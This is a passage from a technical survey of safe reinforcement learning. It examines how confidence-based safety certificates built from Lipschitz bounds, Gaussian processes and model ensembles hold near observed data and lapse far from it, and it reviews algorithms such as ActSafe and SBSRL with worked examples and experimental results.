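The weights $\nu_i(B)$ are unknown but the same for all states and actions, so a transition observed at one state-action pair provides information about every other pair with similar features. The state can still evolve nonlinearly.

The aim is to find a probabilistic controlled invariant set, a random-outcome version of the set $K$ from the previous section. From every state in such a set, some policy keeps the system inside the set for $N$ steps with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. For a candidate set $\Omega$, let $p_j(s)$ be the highest probability of staying in $\Omega$ from step $j$ to step $N$. It is 0 outside $\Omega$. Inside, $p_N(s) = 1$, and the earlier values follow by working backwards:

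$$p_j(s) = \max_a \mathbb E\big[p_{j+1}(s') \mid s,a\big].$$

In a linear process, this expectation is also a weighted sum of the features, so the program can estimate its $d$ weights by least squares. It then subtracts an allowance for uncertainty:

$$\ell_j(s,a) = \hat\theta_j^{\top}\phi(s,a) - \beta_j\,\sigma_j(s,a).$$

The term $\sigma_j$ is large when the data contain few transitions with similar features, and $\beta_j$ sets the confidence level. The program replaces the unknown expectation with $\ell_j$, clipped to $[0, 1]$, and takes the maximum over actions. This gives an estimate $\tilde p_j(s)$, which the program passes back to the previous step.

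The guarantee depends on a confidence event, which plays the role of coverage. The event occurs if, at every step $j$ and for all states and actions, $\ell_j(s,a)$ is no higher than the true expectation of the next estimate $\tilde p_{j+1}$. Because the event covers all actions, choosing the best one afterwards does not weaken the guarantee. If the bound for step $j$ fails with probability at most $\delta_j$, then by the union bound, the probability that any of them fails is at most the sum of the $\delta_j$. With ten steps and $\delta_j = 0.001$, the confidence is at least 99%. The proof uses an independent data set for each step, so that the estimate passed back from later steps does not depend on the data used at the current step.

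For each state in $\Omega$, the program then returns a set of safe actions:

$$\mu_j(s) = \{a : \ell_j(s,a) \ge 1-\varepsilon\}.$$

This set-valued map is non-empty exactly when $\tilde p_j(s) \ge 1-\varepsilon$. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.05$, so the threshold is 0.95, and the estimated probability of staying in $\Omega$ is 0.99. Subtracting an allowance of 0.03 gives 0.96, so the action passes. Subtracting an allowance of 0.06 gives 0.93, so the action fails. If every other action also fails, the map is empty and the outcome is a refusal.

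The probability attached to an action assumes that the best available plan follows it. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that an agent cannot freely combine actions from the maps for different steps. Suppose every state in $\Omega$ has one action that always keeps the system inside and another that keeps it inside 95% of the time. With a perfect model and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, both actions pass. But an agent that takes the second action ten times in a row has only about a 60% chance of staying inside.

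Selection is also a problem when the program searches for $\Omega$. The guarantee applies to a set chosen in advance, but a search may settle on a set because the data happen to make it look safe. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore find a candidate with one data set and check it once with another, independent one. The check then accepts a candidate that isn't a probabilistic controlled invariant set with probability at most $1-\eta$, where $\eta$ is the chosen confidence level. Splitting a recording in half isn't enough if what the agent learned in the first half changed how it behaved in the second. Each further candidate needs fresh data or an additional correction.

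They tested the method on a modified version of MountainCar, in which a weak car must swing back and forth in a valley to climb out. The program filtered the actions of two standard learning algorithms, DQN and SARSA, with 30 random seeds each. The filter raised the number of runs free of violations from 9 to 30 for each algorithm. The number of runs that reached the goal rose from 23 to 28 for DQN and fell from 23 to 20 for SARSA.

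These results don't confirm the theoretical confidence level. The program used 108 features, and Hashimoto and colleagues regard linearity as a practical compromise rather than a literal description of a physical system. They also set the size of the uncertainty allowance with a tuning parameter separate from the theorem's confidence levels. Finally, 30 runs without a violation are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 10% per run.

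## Why certificates hold near the data and lapse far from it

After Theorem 3.1, Thomas and colleagues say that far from the observed states, a predicted set probably has to contain many states to include the true one, so the pessimistic Q-values will be very low. For states in the replay buffer, they find it "plausible to believe" that some action passes the threshold test. They prove neither claim, but both become precise if we assume a limit on how sharply the dynamics change between neighbouring states. The claim about the replay buffer then needs an extra condition, because a record of one harmless step doesn't show what the agent can do next.

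### Sets from a Lipschitz constant

A function has Lipschitz constant $L$ if moving its input by a distance $d$ never moves its output by more than $Ld$. So if the agent's current state-action pair is at distance $d$ from a recorded one, we can use the ball of radius $Ld$ around the recorded next state as the predicted set. This set contains the true next state, provided that $L$ is correct for the dynamics.

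Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, use such sets to explore a system with unknown transitions. They assume one constant $L_s$ for changes of state and another, $L_a$, for changes of action. Each recorded transition $(\bar s, \bar a, \bar s')$ gives a ball around $\bar s'$ with radius

$$L_s\,\|s-\bar s\| + L_a\,\|a-\bar a\|,$$

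and the predicted set is the intersection of all these balls. Say that states are points on a line and $L = 2$. A record at distance 0.2 landed at 1.0, so the next state lies between 0.6 and 1.4. Another record at distance 0.3 landed at 1.8, so the next state lies between 1.2 and 2.4. Together, the two records leave only the interval from 1.2 to 1.4. With no records at all, the predicted set is the whole state space.

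Now let a recorded action land 0.3 inside an invariant set $K$, from which the agent can stay safe under every prediction. For a neighbouring pair, the predicted set fits inside $K$ as long as $Ld \le 0.3$. The action then passes the threshold test. One record thus certifies one step for every pair within

$$d \le \frac{0.3}{L},$$

which is 0.15 for $L = 2$.

If the designer cautiously assumes $L = 6$, the radius shrinks to 0.05. The certificates are still valid, but the agent needs more data to cover the same region. Too small a constant is dangerous because it can certify an unsafe action. If the designer assumes $L = 1$ when the true value is 2, the radius grows to 0.3. At distance 0.25, the predicted set fits inside $K$ with 0.05 to spare, but the system may land 0.5 from the recorded landing and 0.2 outside $K$.

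Data can show that $L$ is too small but can't confirm that it is large enough. If two balls don't overlap, no function with that constant fits the records. But if the agent has only driven on either side of a narrow patch of ice, its records may perfectly fit a constant that is too small for the ice. Some systems have no useful constant. A robot's foot may just clear a step or just catch on it, so two almost identical states can have very different successors. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp et al., 2017) restricts its method to Lipschitz-continuous systems for this reason.

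The number of records the agent needs also grows quickly with the number of variables. If distance means the largest difference in any variable, a radius of 0.15 covers a cube with sides of 0.3. Covering a region with sides of 1 takes four cubes along each dimension, or 16 records for two variables, 4,096 for six and about a million for ten.

### Bounding the error of a learned model

These balls ignore what the agent has learned about the system's general behaviour. A model may predict most of the motion correctly, so that only its error needs a bound. Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, take this approach. If $g$ is the learned model, $L_e$ the Lipschitz constant of its error and $e$ the largest error at the training points, then at distance $d$ from the nearest training point

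$$\|T(s,a) - g(s,a)\| \le L_e d + e.$$

With $L_e = 0.2$ and $e = 0.05$, a prediction that lands 0.3 inside $K$ is enough for a certificate up to a distance of 1.25 from the data, over eight times as far as in the previous example.

Knuth and colleagues trust the model only within a distance $r$ of selected training points. Their planner keeps every step far enough inside this region that the real system also stays in it, despite the model's error. The planner also checks that a feedback controller can correct the deviation at each step. This part of the proof requires at least as many controls as state variables, which rules out an ordinary car.

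The method estimates $L_e$ from the steepest slopes between random pairs of samples. Because the steepest slope in a sample tends to be too low, it fits a distribution for maximum values and uses the upper end of a confidence interval for the distribution's upper limit. Each estimate is high enough with probability 97.5%, and the method needs three such constants, so the overall guarantee holds with probability of about 93%. These probabilities are exact only in the limit of infinitely many samples, so the estimates could still miss a narrow patch of ice.

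In a two-dimensional test with 9,000 training points, the guaranteed bound on tracking error was 0.215, and the largest error measured over 70 start-goal pairs was 0.199. A planner that ignored the trusted region and the feedback condition had an average maximum error of 8.7. On a simulated quadrotor, the bound was 0.134 and the measured errors were about 0.01 or less, while the other planner's errors averaged 10.6.

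A plan that stays near the data keeps the real system there only if feedback corrects drift. In the two-dimensional test, when Knuth and colleagues executed plans from their own method without feedback, the system drifted out of the trusted region, and the maximum error averaged 12.8.

### Sets from a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process is a statistical model that returns a mean prediction $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for every input. Its kernel specifies how closely the values at two inputs are related. The unit squared-exponential kernel, $k = e^{-d^2/2}$, is close to 1 for neighbouring inputs and close to 0 for distant ones. After one noise-free observation, the standard deviation at distance $d$ is

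$$\sigma = \sqrt{1 - e^{-d^2}}.$$

The predicted set for each state variable is the interval $\mu \pm \beta\sigma$, where $\beta$ is a number that the designer chooses. The following table compares its half-width for $\beta = 2$ with the Lipschitz half-width for $L = 2$:

| Distance from the observation | Lipschitz set, $L=2$ | Gaussian process, $\beta=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.59 |
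| 3 | 6.00 | 2.00 |

Near the observation, the two methods give almost the same width. Further away, the Gaussian process interval stops growing, because its underlying assumption is stronger. Every kernel defines a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS, which contains sums of kernel-shaped bumps and the limits of such sums. The RKHS norm of a function is a measure of its size that is large for tall or steep functions. If the unknown function $f$ has a norm of at most $B$ and the observations are free of noise, then at every input $z$

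$$|f(z) - \mu(z)| \le B\,\sigma(z).$$

Setting $\beta = B$ therefore guarantees coverage everywhere, including for any action the greedy policy selects. For this kernel, a norm of at most 2 also implies a Lipschitz constant of at most 2 and values between −2 and 2. At distance 3 the mean is almost back to its starting value of 0 and the interval runs from about −2 to 2, so the observation hardly narrows the range that the norm bound already allows.

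The standard deviation depends on where the agent made its observations but not on what it observed. If the true norm is 10 instead of 2, the half-widths in the table should be five times as large, but $\sigma$ stays the same. Surprising observations don't widen the intervals either, unless the designer changes the kernel or $\beta$ in response.

With noisy observations, $\beta$ must be larger. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, use a formula that amounts to

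$$\beta = B + \sqrt{\ln\det\!\big(I + K_n/\nu^2\big) + 2\ln(n_x/\delta)}.$$

Here $K_n$ is the matrix of kernel values between the $n$ observed inputs, $\nu$ is the noise level, $n_x$ is the number of state variables and $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure. For $B = 2$, $\nu = 0.1$, $n_x = 4$ and $\delta = 0.05$, $\beta$ must be about 5.7 with one observation and about 24 with a hundred observations that are far apart.

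Berkenkamp and colleagues consider the theoretical intervals too conservative and use $\beta = 2$ in their experiments. They acknowledge that this gives high confidence for each state separately, but not for all states at once. As the previous section showed, per-state confidence isn't enough when a planner searches for the action that looks best.

The same shortcut is common in safe Bayesian optimisation, in which a program tunes a controller by trial while trying to avoid dangerous settings. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) report in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that, to their knowledge, all earlier implementations of one popular family of algorithms replaced the theoretical $\beta$ with a rule of thumb, usually 2, and so lost their safety guarantee. In numerical experiments, even fairly easy functions sometimes fell outside the resulting intervals.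 They also tested a proper $\beta$ only slightly larger than the usual choice. It kept the system safe when the assumed norm was correct, but assuming too small a norm led to significant safety violations.

The larger problem is that nobody knows how to derive a bound on the RKHS norm from ordinary engineering knowledge. Fiedler and colleagues therefore use only a Lipschitz constant and a bound on the noise to decide which settings are safe. An engineer can sometimes derive a Lipschitz constant from physics or a detailed simulation. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), the longer study behind their summary, this method was safe and also outperformed existing methods on several classes of functions.

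Other researchers estimate the norm from data. This is difficult because the mean of a noise-free Gaussian process has the smallest norm of any function that fits the observations, so its norm can't exceed the true one. *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) estimates an upper bound and lets it vary between regions, so a steep region doesn't force wide intervals everywhere. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately overestimates the norm and proves a safety guarantee for the resulting algorithm. It also argues that estimating a Lipschitz constant is about as hard, so assuming a Lipschitz constant instead helps only if the designer knows its value.

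### From a wide set to a refusal

A robot must stay within 1 metre of the centre line of a corridor. Its state also includes its speed, so a robot in the middle of the corridor can still be far from the data. A Gaussian process with one observation and $\beta = 2$ predicts the robot's next sideways position in metres.

The corridor is 2 metres wide, so an interval with a half-width above 1 metre cannot fit inside it, wherever its centre is. By the formula for $\sigma$, the half-width exceeds this limit when the robot's state is more than 0.54 from the recorded state. The predicted set for every action then contains a violation. This includes steering towards the middle, because the prediction is too uncertain to rule out the robot drifting into a wall.

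With the rewards and penalty of the earlier example, an action whose predicted set contains a violation has a pessimistic Q-value of at most $-1.25$, below the threshold of 0. The result is a refusal, even if every action is in fact harmless.

With the safety-only reward, this refusal also causes every action that might lead to this state to fail. The original test can still approve an action two steps before that state, as it approved advancing from $s$ in the earlier example.

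The test correctly stops issuing certificates where the data no longer support them, but this depends on the prediction sets growing with distance from the data. A Gaussian process with a suitable kernel produces sets that grow this way, whereas a neural ensemble's sets can stay narrow far from the data.

### Why the data must close a loop

Suppose a car has driven for 1,000 steps without a violation, never visiting the same state twice. The agent assumes nothing about untried actions, so each may lead anywhere. It hasn't tried any action in the last state, so it can't certify any action there. The only action recorded in the previous state leads to this last state, so with the safety-only reward the agent can't certify that action either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier state, so the agent can't certify any of the 1,000 recorded actions, although it has seen that none of them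 caused a violation.

If the last step instead returns the car to exactly the state it was in after 400 steps, all 1,000 actions pass. The car can repeat the last 600 actions forever, so the 600 states in this loop form an invariant set, and the first 400 actions lead into it.

In a continuous system, the car will almost never return to exactly the same state, and repeating the recorded actions from a nearby state may not keep it close to the recorded path. If it starts within 0.1 of a recorded state and $L = 2$, the deviation may double at every step, to 3.2 after five steps. The data must also be sufficient to find actions that steer the car back, as the feedback controller of Knuth and colleagues does. More precisely, every state that the predictions allow must have an action whose predicted set stays inside the same region.

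The rapid-failure assumption avoids this problem for the recorded states. An unsafe action leads to a violation within $H^*+1$ steps, so if the car was still driving normally $H^*+1$ steps after an action, that action was safe. With $H^* = 25$, this proves that all but the last 25 of the 1,000 actions were safe, without any loop. Most states in the replay buffer therefore have a known safe action. The pessimistic Q-values reflect this only if the rewards along the way are high enough. The argument also requires deterministic dynamics and does not cover neighbouring states, from which the agent would reach new states.

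### Growing the certified region

An agent without any safe starting point can't take its first action. Bıyık and colleagues therefore assume an initial safe set $S_0$ in which the agent already knows how to get from any state to any other. They then enlarge it as follows:

1. Add every state that has an action whose whole predicted set lies inside the current safe set.
2. Repeat until no more states qualify.
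3. Try an uncertain action whose predicted set lies inside the safe set, record the result and start again.

Every new state has an action that leads into the old safe set, and from there the agent can return to $S_0$. New records only add balls to the intersections, so the predicted sets never grow and old certificates stay valid. Growing the safe set from $S_0$ finds only states with a certified way back to $S_0$, whereas the procedure in the section on the threshold test finds the largest invariant set by starting with the full state space and removing unsuitable states.

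In one simulation, a robot jumps along a line with increasingly deep mud on both sides. At position 9 it gets stuck, which counts as unsafe. The initial safe set runs from −3 to 3, and a jump of −3 from position 3 lands at 0. Since $L_s$ is 3, the same jump from position $3+d$ must land within $3d$ of 0, so it stays inside the safe set for $d \le 1$. This one record extends the safe set to position 4. From there, the mud shortens the same jump, and the robot lands at 1.5 instead of 1. This is only 2.5 inside the new edge, so the next extension from this jump is $2.5/3 \approx 0.83$.

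Where the agent chooses to experiment also matters. In a second simulation, on hilly ground, an agent that always sought the largest immediate extension of its safe set reached −6.2 on one side and then stayed near that edge. On the other side, its safe set never grew past 1.7, although the robot could have gone to 6.6. An agent that tried to reduce its uncertainty about all transitions did better, but none of the methods found the full safe set within 600 actions. Both simulations had only one state variable, and Bıyık and colleagues warn that the boundary to explore grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

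Berkenkamp and colleagues use a Gaussian process to grow a region of attraction, a set of states from which a given policy always brings the system back to a resting point. They verify this region with a Lyapunov function, which works like height on a landscape. If the worst predicted next state is lower than the current one throughout a basin, the system can't leave it. They start with a policy that works near the resting point, collect data inside the basin where the model is least certain, and then look for a policy with a larger basin. With the theoretical $\beta$, they prove that after finitely many measurements the agent knows at least as much of the region as an ideal learner whose remaining uncertainty is a chosen $\epsilon$. On a simulated pendulum with $\beta = 2$, the region grew considerably within 50 measurements and stayed inside the true region.

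### Exploring without resets

Prajapat and colleagues prove a similar result for an agent that learns during one continuous run. They assume a known bound on the RKHS norm, Lipschitz-continuous dynamics and bounded noise. The initial safe set must be invariant under every model the data allow, and the agent must be able to move between any two states in the set within a fixed time. A region around a resting point may meet these conditions.

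Every plan must keep the system within its limits and return it to the safe set under all plausible models. Among these plans, the agent looks for one that visits a poorly understood state under at least one of the models. It learns something whether or not the real system follows that model. If the real path stays close to the predicted one, the agent reaches a state it knows little about. Otherwise, the model must have been inaccurate somewhere along the path, and the agent has collected data there.

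Let $\epsilon_c$ be the target accuracy. If the model were that accurate everywhere along the path and there were no noise, the real and predicted paths could differ by at most the earlier bound on compounding errors. A larger difference proves that the agent has passed through a state with uncertainty above $\epsilon_c$. A smaller difference can still make the agent miss the intended state, so it has to aim for a state whose uncertainty exceeds $\epsilon_c$ by enough to allow for the miss. For $\epsilon_c = 0.01$, $L = 1.2$ and ten steps, the paths can differ by up to 0.26. If the uncertainty changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, aiming for an uncertainty of at least 0.27 is enough. For thirty steps, the required value is almost 12, so long plans are of little use for precise learning.

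With probability at least $1-\delta$, the system stays within its limits at all times, and exploration ends after at most $n^*$ plans. The agent has then certified every policy that satisfies the limits with a margin $\epsilon$, returns to the safe set, and can be reached from an already certified policy by gradual changes that pass only through other such policies. Some of these policies may need a few extra steps at the start to move within the safe set. The noise sets a lower limit on $\epsilon$. Halving $\epsilon_c$ at least quadruples the bound $n^*$.

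The restriction to gradual changes can prevent a safe route from being certified. For example, a drone may be able to pass a pillar on either side but start with policies that pass on the left. Shifting its path gradually to the right would take it into the pillar, so it may never certify the right-hand route, even if that route is safe and faster.

Exploring everything is also wasteful if the agent has a particular task. SageDynX, a second algorithm by Prajapat and colleagues, explores only until the reward the agent can guarantee is close to the highest reward that any plausible model allows. It also replans as soon as it has useful new data, keeping a safe route back without having to follow it. Prajapat and colleagues demonstrate SageDynX on car racing and on a drone subject to aerodynamic effects.

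### ActSafe

*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) studies learning in separate episodes. The dynamics are also Lipschitz continuous with a bounded RKHS norm, and the noise is Gaussian. The agent starts with a set of safe policies instead of a safe set of states, and the designer might obtain these policies from a simulator or from demonstrations. "Safe" means that the expected total cost of an episode is at most $d$, so a policy can meet the limit and still have an occasional collision.

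In the theoretical version, the agent certifies a new policy $\pi$ if it is close enough to a policy $\pi'$ that is already in the safe set:

$$P_n(\pi') + D(\pi,\pi') \le d.$$

The first term is the highest expected cost of $\pi'$ under any plausible model. The second, $D$, bounds how much the cost can rise when the agent switches to $\pi$. This bound is so loose that the safe set grows in tiny steps. For example, with 100 steps per episode, costs of at most 1 per step, Lipschitz constants of 1 and a noise level of 0.1, $D \approx 100{,}000x$ for two policies whose actions always differ by $x$. If the cost limit is 10 and the known policy costs at most 5, the new policy's actions can differ by at most about 0.00005.

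The agent first runs the safe policies that take it through the most uncertain states, which allows it to certify more policies. After $n^*$ episodes, it switches to maximising the task reward. As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every episode meets the cost limit and the final policy is nearly optimal among those the agent could reach by a given number of expansions. $n^*$ is finite but can be enormous because its formula contains the sixth power of the episode length, a factor that grows 64-fold when the length doubles.

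The experiments use a more practical test, which accepts a policy if its cost stays below the limit under every plausible model. With Gaussian processes on a pendulum and a cart-pole, the agent incurred no safety costs in ten episodes of exploration. A version that planned with only the mean prediction incurred costs, as did an exploration method without safety constraints. The first agent's caution somewhat lowered its final reward.

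For control from camera images, As and colleagues replace the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks. They consider it impractical to guarantee safety with a randomly initialised network and no prior knowledge, so they give the agent a warm-up of 200,000 steps of data collection during which violations carry no penalty. After the warm-up, the agent still occasionally violated the constraints, but much less often than the methods they compared it with. The warm-up replaces the initial safe set that the theorem requires, and the ensemble has no proven bound on its errors.

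## Using an ensemble as the set: how many models, and what they miss

Thomas and colleagues suggest using the mean predictions of an ensemble's networks as the predicted set, so five networks give a set of five points. In a continuous state space, the true next state almost never equals any of them. Suppose a car will stop 3.02 metres short of a pedestrian and the networks predict 2.9, 3.0, 3.1, 3.1 and 3.3 metres. These are good predictions, but the set doesn't contain the true state. The coverage assumption of Theorem 3.1, read literally, therefore fails for almost every state and action.

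The lower bound may hold anyway, because the set only has to contain a state whose value is no higher than the true next state's. If less room means a lower value, the prediction of 2.9 metres is enough. If each network is equally likely to predict too much room or too little, independently of the others, all five predict too much in one case out of 32, or about 3%. With eleven networks this happens about once in 2,000 cases, so by the union bound the chance of it happening at least once in eleven steps is at most about 0.5%.

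But networks trained on the same data don't make independent errors, and states with many variables have no obvious order from bad to good. A guarantee has to account for prediction error in some other way.

### Two ways to allow for the gap

Suppose that for every state and action, at least one network predicts a point within $\varepsilon$ of the true next state, though not necessarily the same network each time. The first repair is to put a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around each predicted point and use the union of the balls as the set. This set contains the true next state, so the theorem applies without any other change.

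The program now has to find the worst state in each ball. If it works with an invariant set $K$, it can simply check that every predicted point lies at least $\varepsilon$ inside $K$. This leads to more refusals near the edge. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ metres, a car that all five networks predict will stop 0.1 metres short of the pedestrian gets no certificate.

The second repair keeps the five points and corrects the result. Let $\tilde V(s)$ be the true value of the best action in state $s$, including the penalty, and let $\underline V(s)$ be the pessimistic one. Assume that $\tilde V$ has Lipschitz constant $L$. Let $E$ be the largest amount by which any pessimistic Q-value exceeds the true one, and let $\hat s$ be the predicted point within $\varepsilon$ of $T(s,a)$. Then

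$$\begin{aligned}\underline Q^*(s,a) &\le \tilde r(s,a) + \gamma \underline V(\hat s) \\ &\le \tilde r(s,a) + \gamma\big(\tilde V(\hat s) + E\big) \\ &\le \tilde r(s,a) + \gamma\big(\tilde V(T(s,a)) + L\varepsilon + E\big) \\ &= \tilde Q^*(s,a) + \gamma(L\varepsilon + E).\end{aligned}$$

This holds for every state and action, so $E \le \gamma(L\varepsilon + E)$, and therefore

$$E \le \frac{\gamma L\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

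If the designer raises the safety threshold by this amount, every action that reaches it is safe. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $L = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the increase is 0.99, which is small compared with the highest possible return of 100 when rewards run from 0 to 1.

Unfortunately, $\tilde V$ cannot have a Lipschitz constant at the edge of the irrecoverable region. A recoverable state has a value of at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. From an irrecoverable state, the violation comes within $H^*$ steps. Putting the corrected penalty condition into the formula for the best possible return from there shows that the state's value is below

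$$\frac{r_{\min}}{1-\gamma} - \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma}.$$

The value therefore drops at the edge by more than $(r_{\max}-r_{\min})/\gamma$, which is about 1.01 in the example above. A car at 20 metres per second can stop for a pedestrian 25.01 metres away but not for one 24.99 metres away. Two states on opposite sides of the edge can be as close as we like, so no finite $L$ allows for the drop.

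A larger $H^*$ or a different penalty doesn't help, because the drop in value separates safe actions from unsafe ones. If failure took longer and longer towards the edge, as with the leaning pole, the value might change smoothly, but then no single $H^*$ would exist and the penalty argument would fail. So the second repair is incompatible with the theorem's other assumptions in a state space without gaps.

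The error is also dangerous. If the car will have 24.95 metres left and the five networks predict between 25.1 and 25.3, all the predicted states are recoverable but the true state is not. Balls of radius 0.2 metres around the predictions include the true state, but the designer still needs to know how many predictions it takes for one to fall within $\varepsilon$ of it.

### Drawing complete models at random

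*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* answers this question for models drawn from a Gaussian process. The previous section used Gaussian processes to compute an interval for each prediction. A Gaussian process is also a probability distribution over functions, so a program can sample complete models of the dynamics from it.

The paper's algorithm, SBSRL, learns in episodes of $T$ steps and must keep the expected total cost of every episode within a limit $d$. Each next state equals an unknown function of the current state and action plus Gaussian noise. The designer supplies an initial estimate of this function and a bound $B$ on the RKHS norm of the estimate's error in each state variable. Before learning starts, the program draws $M$ models from a Gaussian process centred on the estimate. It accepts a policy only if its expected cost is low enough in every model, so it doesn't have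 to identify the model closest to the truth.

The paper adapts a theorem from *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, by Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), to find how large $M$ must be. Let $d_x$ be the number of state variables. If

$$M \ge \frac{\ln\delta}{\ln\!\big(1 - e^{-d_x(B^2/2 + \varphi(\zeta))}\big)},$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$, at least one model is within $\zeta$ of the truth in every state variable, at every state and action.

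The formula builds on the small-ball probability, $e^{-\varphi(\zeta)}$. This is the chance that a random function from a Gaussian process centred on zero stays within $\zeta$ of zero at every input. The true dynamics usually differ from the initial estimate, and moving the target away from the centre by a function of norm $B$ multiplies this chance by at least $e^{-B^2/2}$. The program draws the $d_x$ state variables independently, so the chance that a single model is close in all of them is at least

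$$p = e^{-d_x(B^2/2+\varphi(\zeta))}.$$

All $M$ models miss with probability at most $(1-p)^M$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $M$ gives the lemma.

For example, let $B = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and, as an illustrative exponent, $\varphi(\zeta) = 3$. This exponent means that a random function has a 5% chance of staying within $\zeta$ of zero everywhere.

| State variables | Models needed |
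|---|---|
| 1 | 98 |
| 2 | about 3,300 |
| 4 | about 3.6 million |
| 7 | about 131 billion |

A poor initial estimate increases the number of models needed far more than a higher confidence level does. With one state variable, lowering $\delta$ from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the number from 98 to 151, whereas a poor initial estimate with $B = 3$ raises it from 98 to about 5,400.

The number of models needed also depends on the required accuracy $\zeta$. Prajapat and colleagues give upper bounds on the small-ball exponent for common kernels. For the Matérn family, the bound grows like $(1/\zeta)^{d/\nu}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $\nu$ measures how smooth the functions are. With five inputs and $\nu = 2.5$, halving $\zeta$ multiplies the bound by four. If the exponent itself rose from 3 to 12, about 800,000 models would be needed even for a single state variable. For the squared-exponential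 kernel, the bound grows only as a power of $\ln(1/\zeta)$.

The lemma requires only the norm bound, so the real system need not be a typical draw from the Gaussian process. This makes the lemma stronger than the usual guarantees for randomly sampled scenarios. Those guarantees give a low probability of failure for systems drawn from the same distribution as the scenarios, but the agent faces one fixed system.

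A computer cannot store a random function's values at infinitely many inputs, so a program can generate them only where a simulation needs them, as long as it conditions each new value on those already generated for the same function. Each model then stays consistent, as if the program had drawn the whole function at the start.

### Clipping and tightening

As the agent collects data, SBSRL fits a Gaussian process to it and computes a confidence interval for each prediction. If a model's prediction falls outside the interval, SBSRL moves it to the nearest endpoint, which the paper calls truncation. For example, if the true value is 1.0, the interval runs from 0.8 to 1.1 and a model predicts 1.3, truncation changes the prediction to 1.1. As long as the intervals contain the true values, truncation never moves a prediction further from the truth, so a model that was within $\zeta$ of the truth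 at the start stays within $\zeta$. The other models become more realistic, so the agent can accept more policies.

Alternatively, the program can draw new models after each episode from the Gaussian process fitted to the data so far. These are generally closer to the true dynamics, so fewer may suffice. However, each new draw might not include a model that is close enough, so the program has to divide $\delta$ among all the episodes.

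Even the closest model may be wrong by $\zeta$ in each variable. SBSRL therefore requires an expected cost of at most $d - \Delta_\zeta$ in every model, with

$$\Delta_\zeta = \frac{\zeta\sqrt{d_x}\,T^2 C_{\max}}{\sigma_w}.$$

Here $C_{\max}$ is the highest possible cost per step and $\sigma_w$ is the standard deviation of the noise. An error of $\zeta$ in each variable shifts the distribution of the next state by at most $\zeta\sqrt{d_x}$. If this shift is small compared with the noise, the true and predicted distributions overlap almost completely. Each shift changes the expected future cost by at most $TC_{\max}\zeta\sqrt{d_x}/\sigma_w$, and summing over $T$ steps gives the formula.

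The safety theorem then needs just one line. If $f^*$ is the true system, $f^m$ the close model and $J_c$ the expected cost of a policy $\pi$,

$$J_c(\pi,f^*) \le J_c(\pi,f^m) + \Delta_\zeta \le d.$$

With probability at least $1-2\delta$, this holds in every episode and for every policy that passes the test in all $M$ models. One $\delta$ covers the case where no model is close, and the other covers the case where the confidence intervals don't contain the true values. Because one model is close at every state and action, the guarantee also holds for whichever policy the planner picks.

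It is difficult to make $\Delta_\zeta$ small enough. SBSRL starts with at least one policy that is safe under every system the initial assumptions allow, and $\Delta_\zeta$ must be smaller than the margin by which this policy meets the limit. For example, $\zeta$ must be below 0.000025 if the margin is 5, episodes last 100 steps, costs are at most 1 per step, the noise level is 0.1 and the state has four variables.

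If the kernel has unit variance, a random function is within $\zeta$ of zero at a single input with probability about $0.8\zeta$, or 0.00002. The probability that it stays that close everywhere can't be higher, so with $B = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the lemma requires more than $10^{20}$ models. The paper acknowledges that the number can be large and reports that far fewer were enough in practice.

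SBSRL also has to explore, so it requires each policy to pass through states where the Gaussian process is uncertain enough, and it stops exploring when no safe policy does. The paper proves that exploration stops after finitely many episodes. The final policy then gets nearly as much reward as the best policy the agent can reach by gradual changes if every policy along the way, including the last, meets the cost limit with a margin.

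As with ActSafe, the guarantee covers only the expected cost of an episode. If a collision has a cost of 100 and the limit is 10, a policy that crashes in one episode out of ten can pass. The paper lists guarantees for individual states as future work, with Thomas and colleagues as its example, whereas Theorem 3.1 covers the next state itself. The paper's proof also doesn't apply to the deterministic systems of Theorem 3.1, because $\Delta_\zeta$ grows without limit as the noise approaches zero.

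### Results with 30 models and with five

On two standard simulated tasks, SBSRL with Gaussian processes met the safety constraint in every episode with five random seeds and earned close to the best possible reward. The agent had to swing up a pendulum without turning it too fast, and swing up a pole on a cart without moving the cart too far from the centre. A version that checked the constraint only in the mean prediction violated it on both tasks.

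The experiments used 30 models, to match the amount of computation used by the earlier ActSafe method. This is too few by the lemma, which guarantees only about a 60% chance that 30 models include a close one, even in the one-variable example above. The main experiments also drew each transition separately instead of drawing complete functions. This is faster, but the lemma doesn't apply, because a simulated system can then behave differently each time it returns to the same state.

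A comparison of three sampling methods suggests that this shortcut did little harm on these tasks. The version that followed the theory and the one that drew each transition separately had no violations. The third, which drew new functions after every episode, slightly exceeded the cost limit on the cart-pole task. All three optimised a reward with a fixed penalty for exceeding the limit, so even the version closest to the theory didn't enforce it exactly.

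The researchers replaced the Gaussian process with five neural networks for a real remote-controlled race car. The car had to drive around an obstacle made of tyres, with 60 control steps a second. To cope with delays, the program took 45 input numbers from a window of past measurements and commands. Gaussian processes scale poorly to so many inputs because the computation they need grows with the cube of the number of data points.

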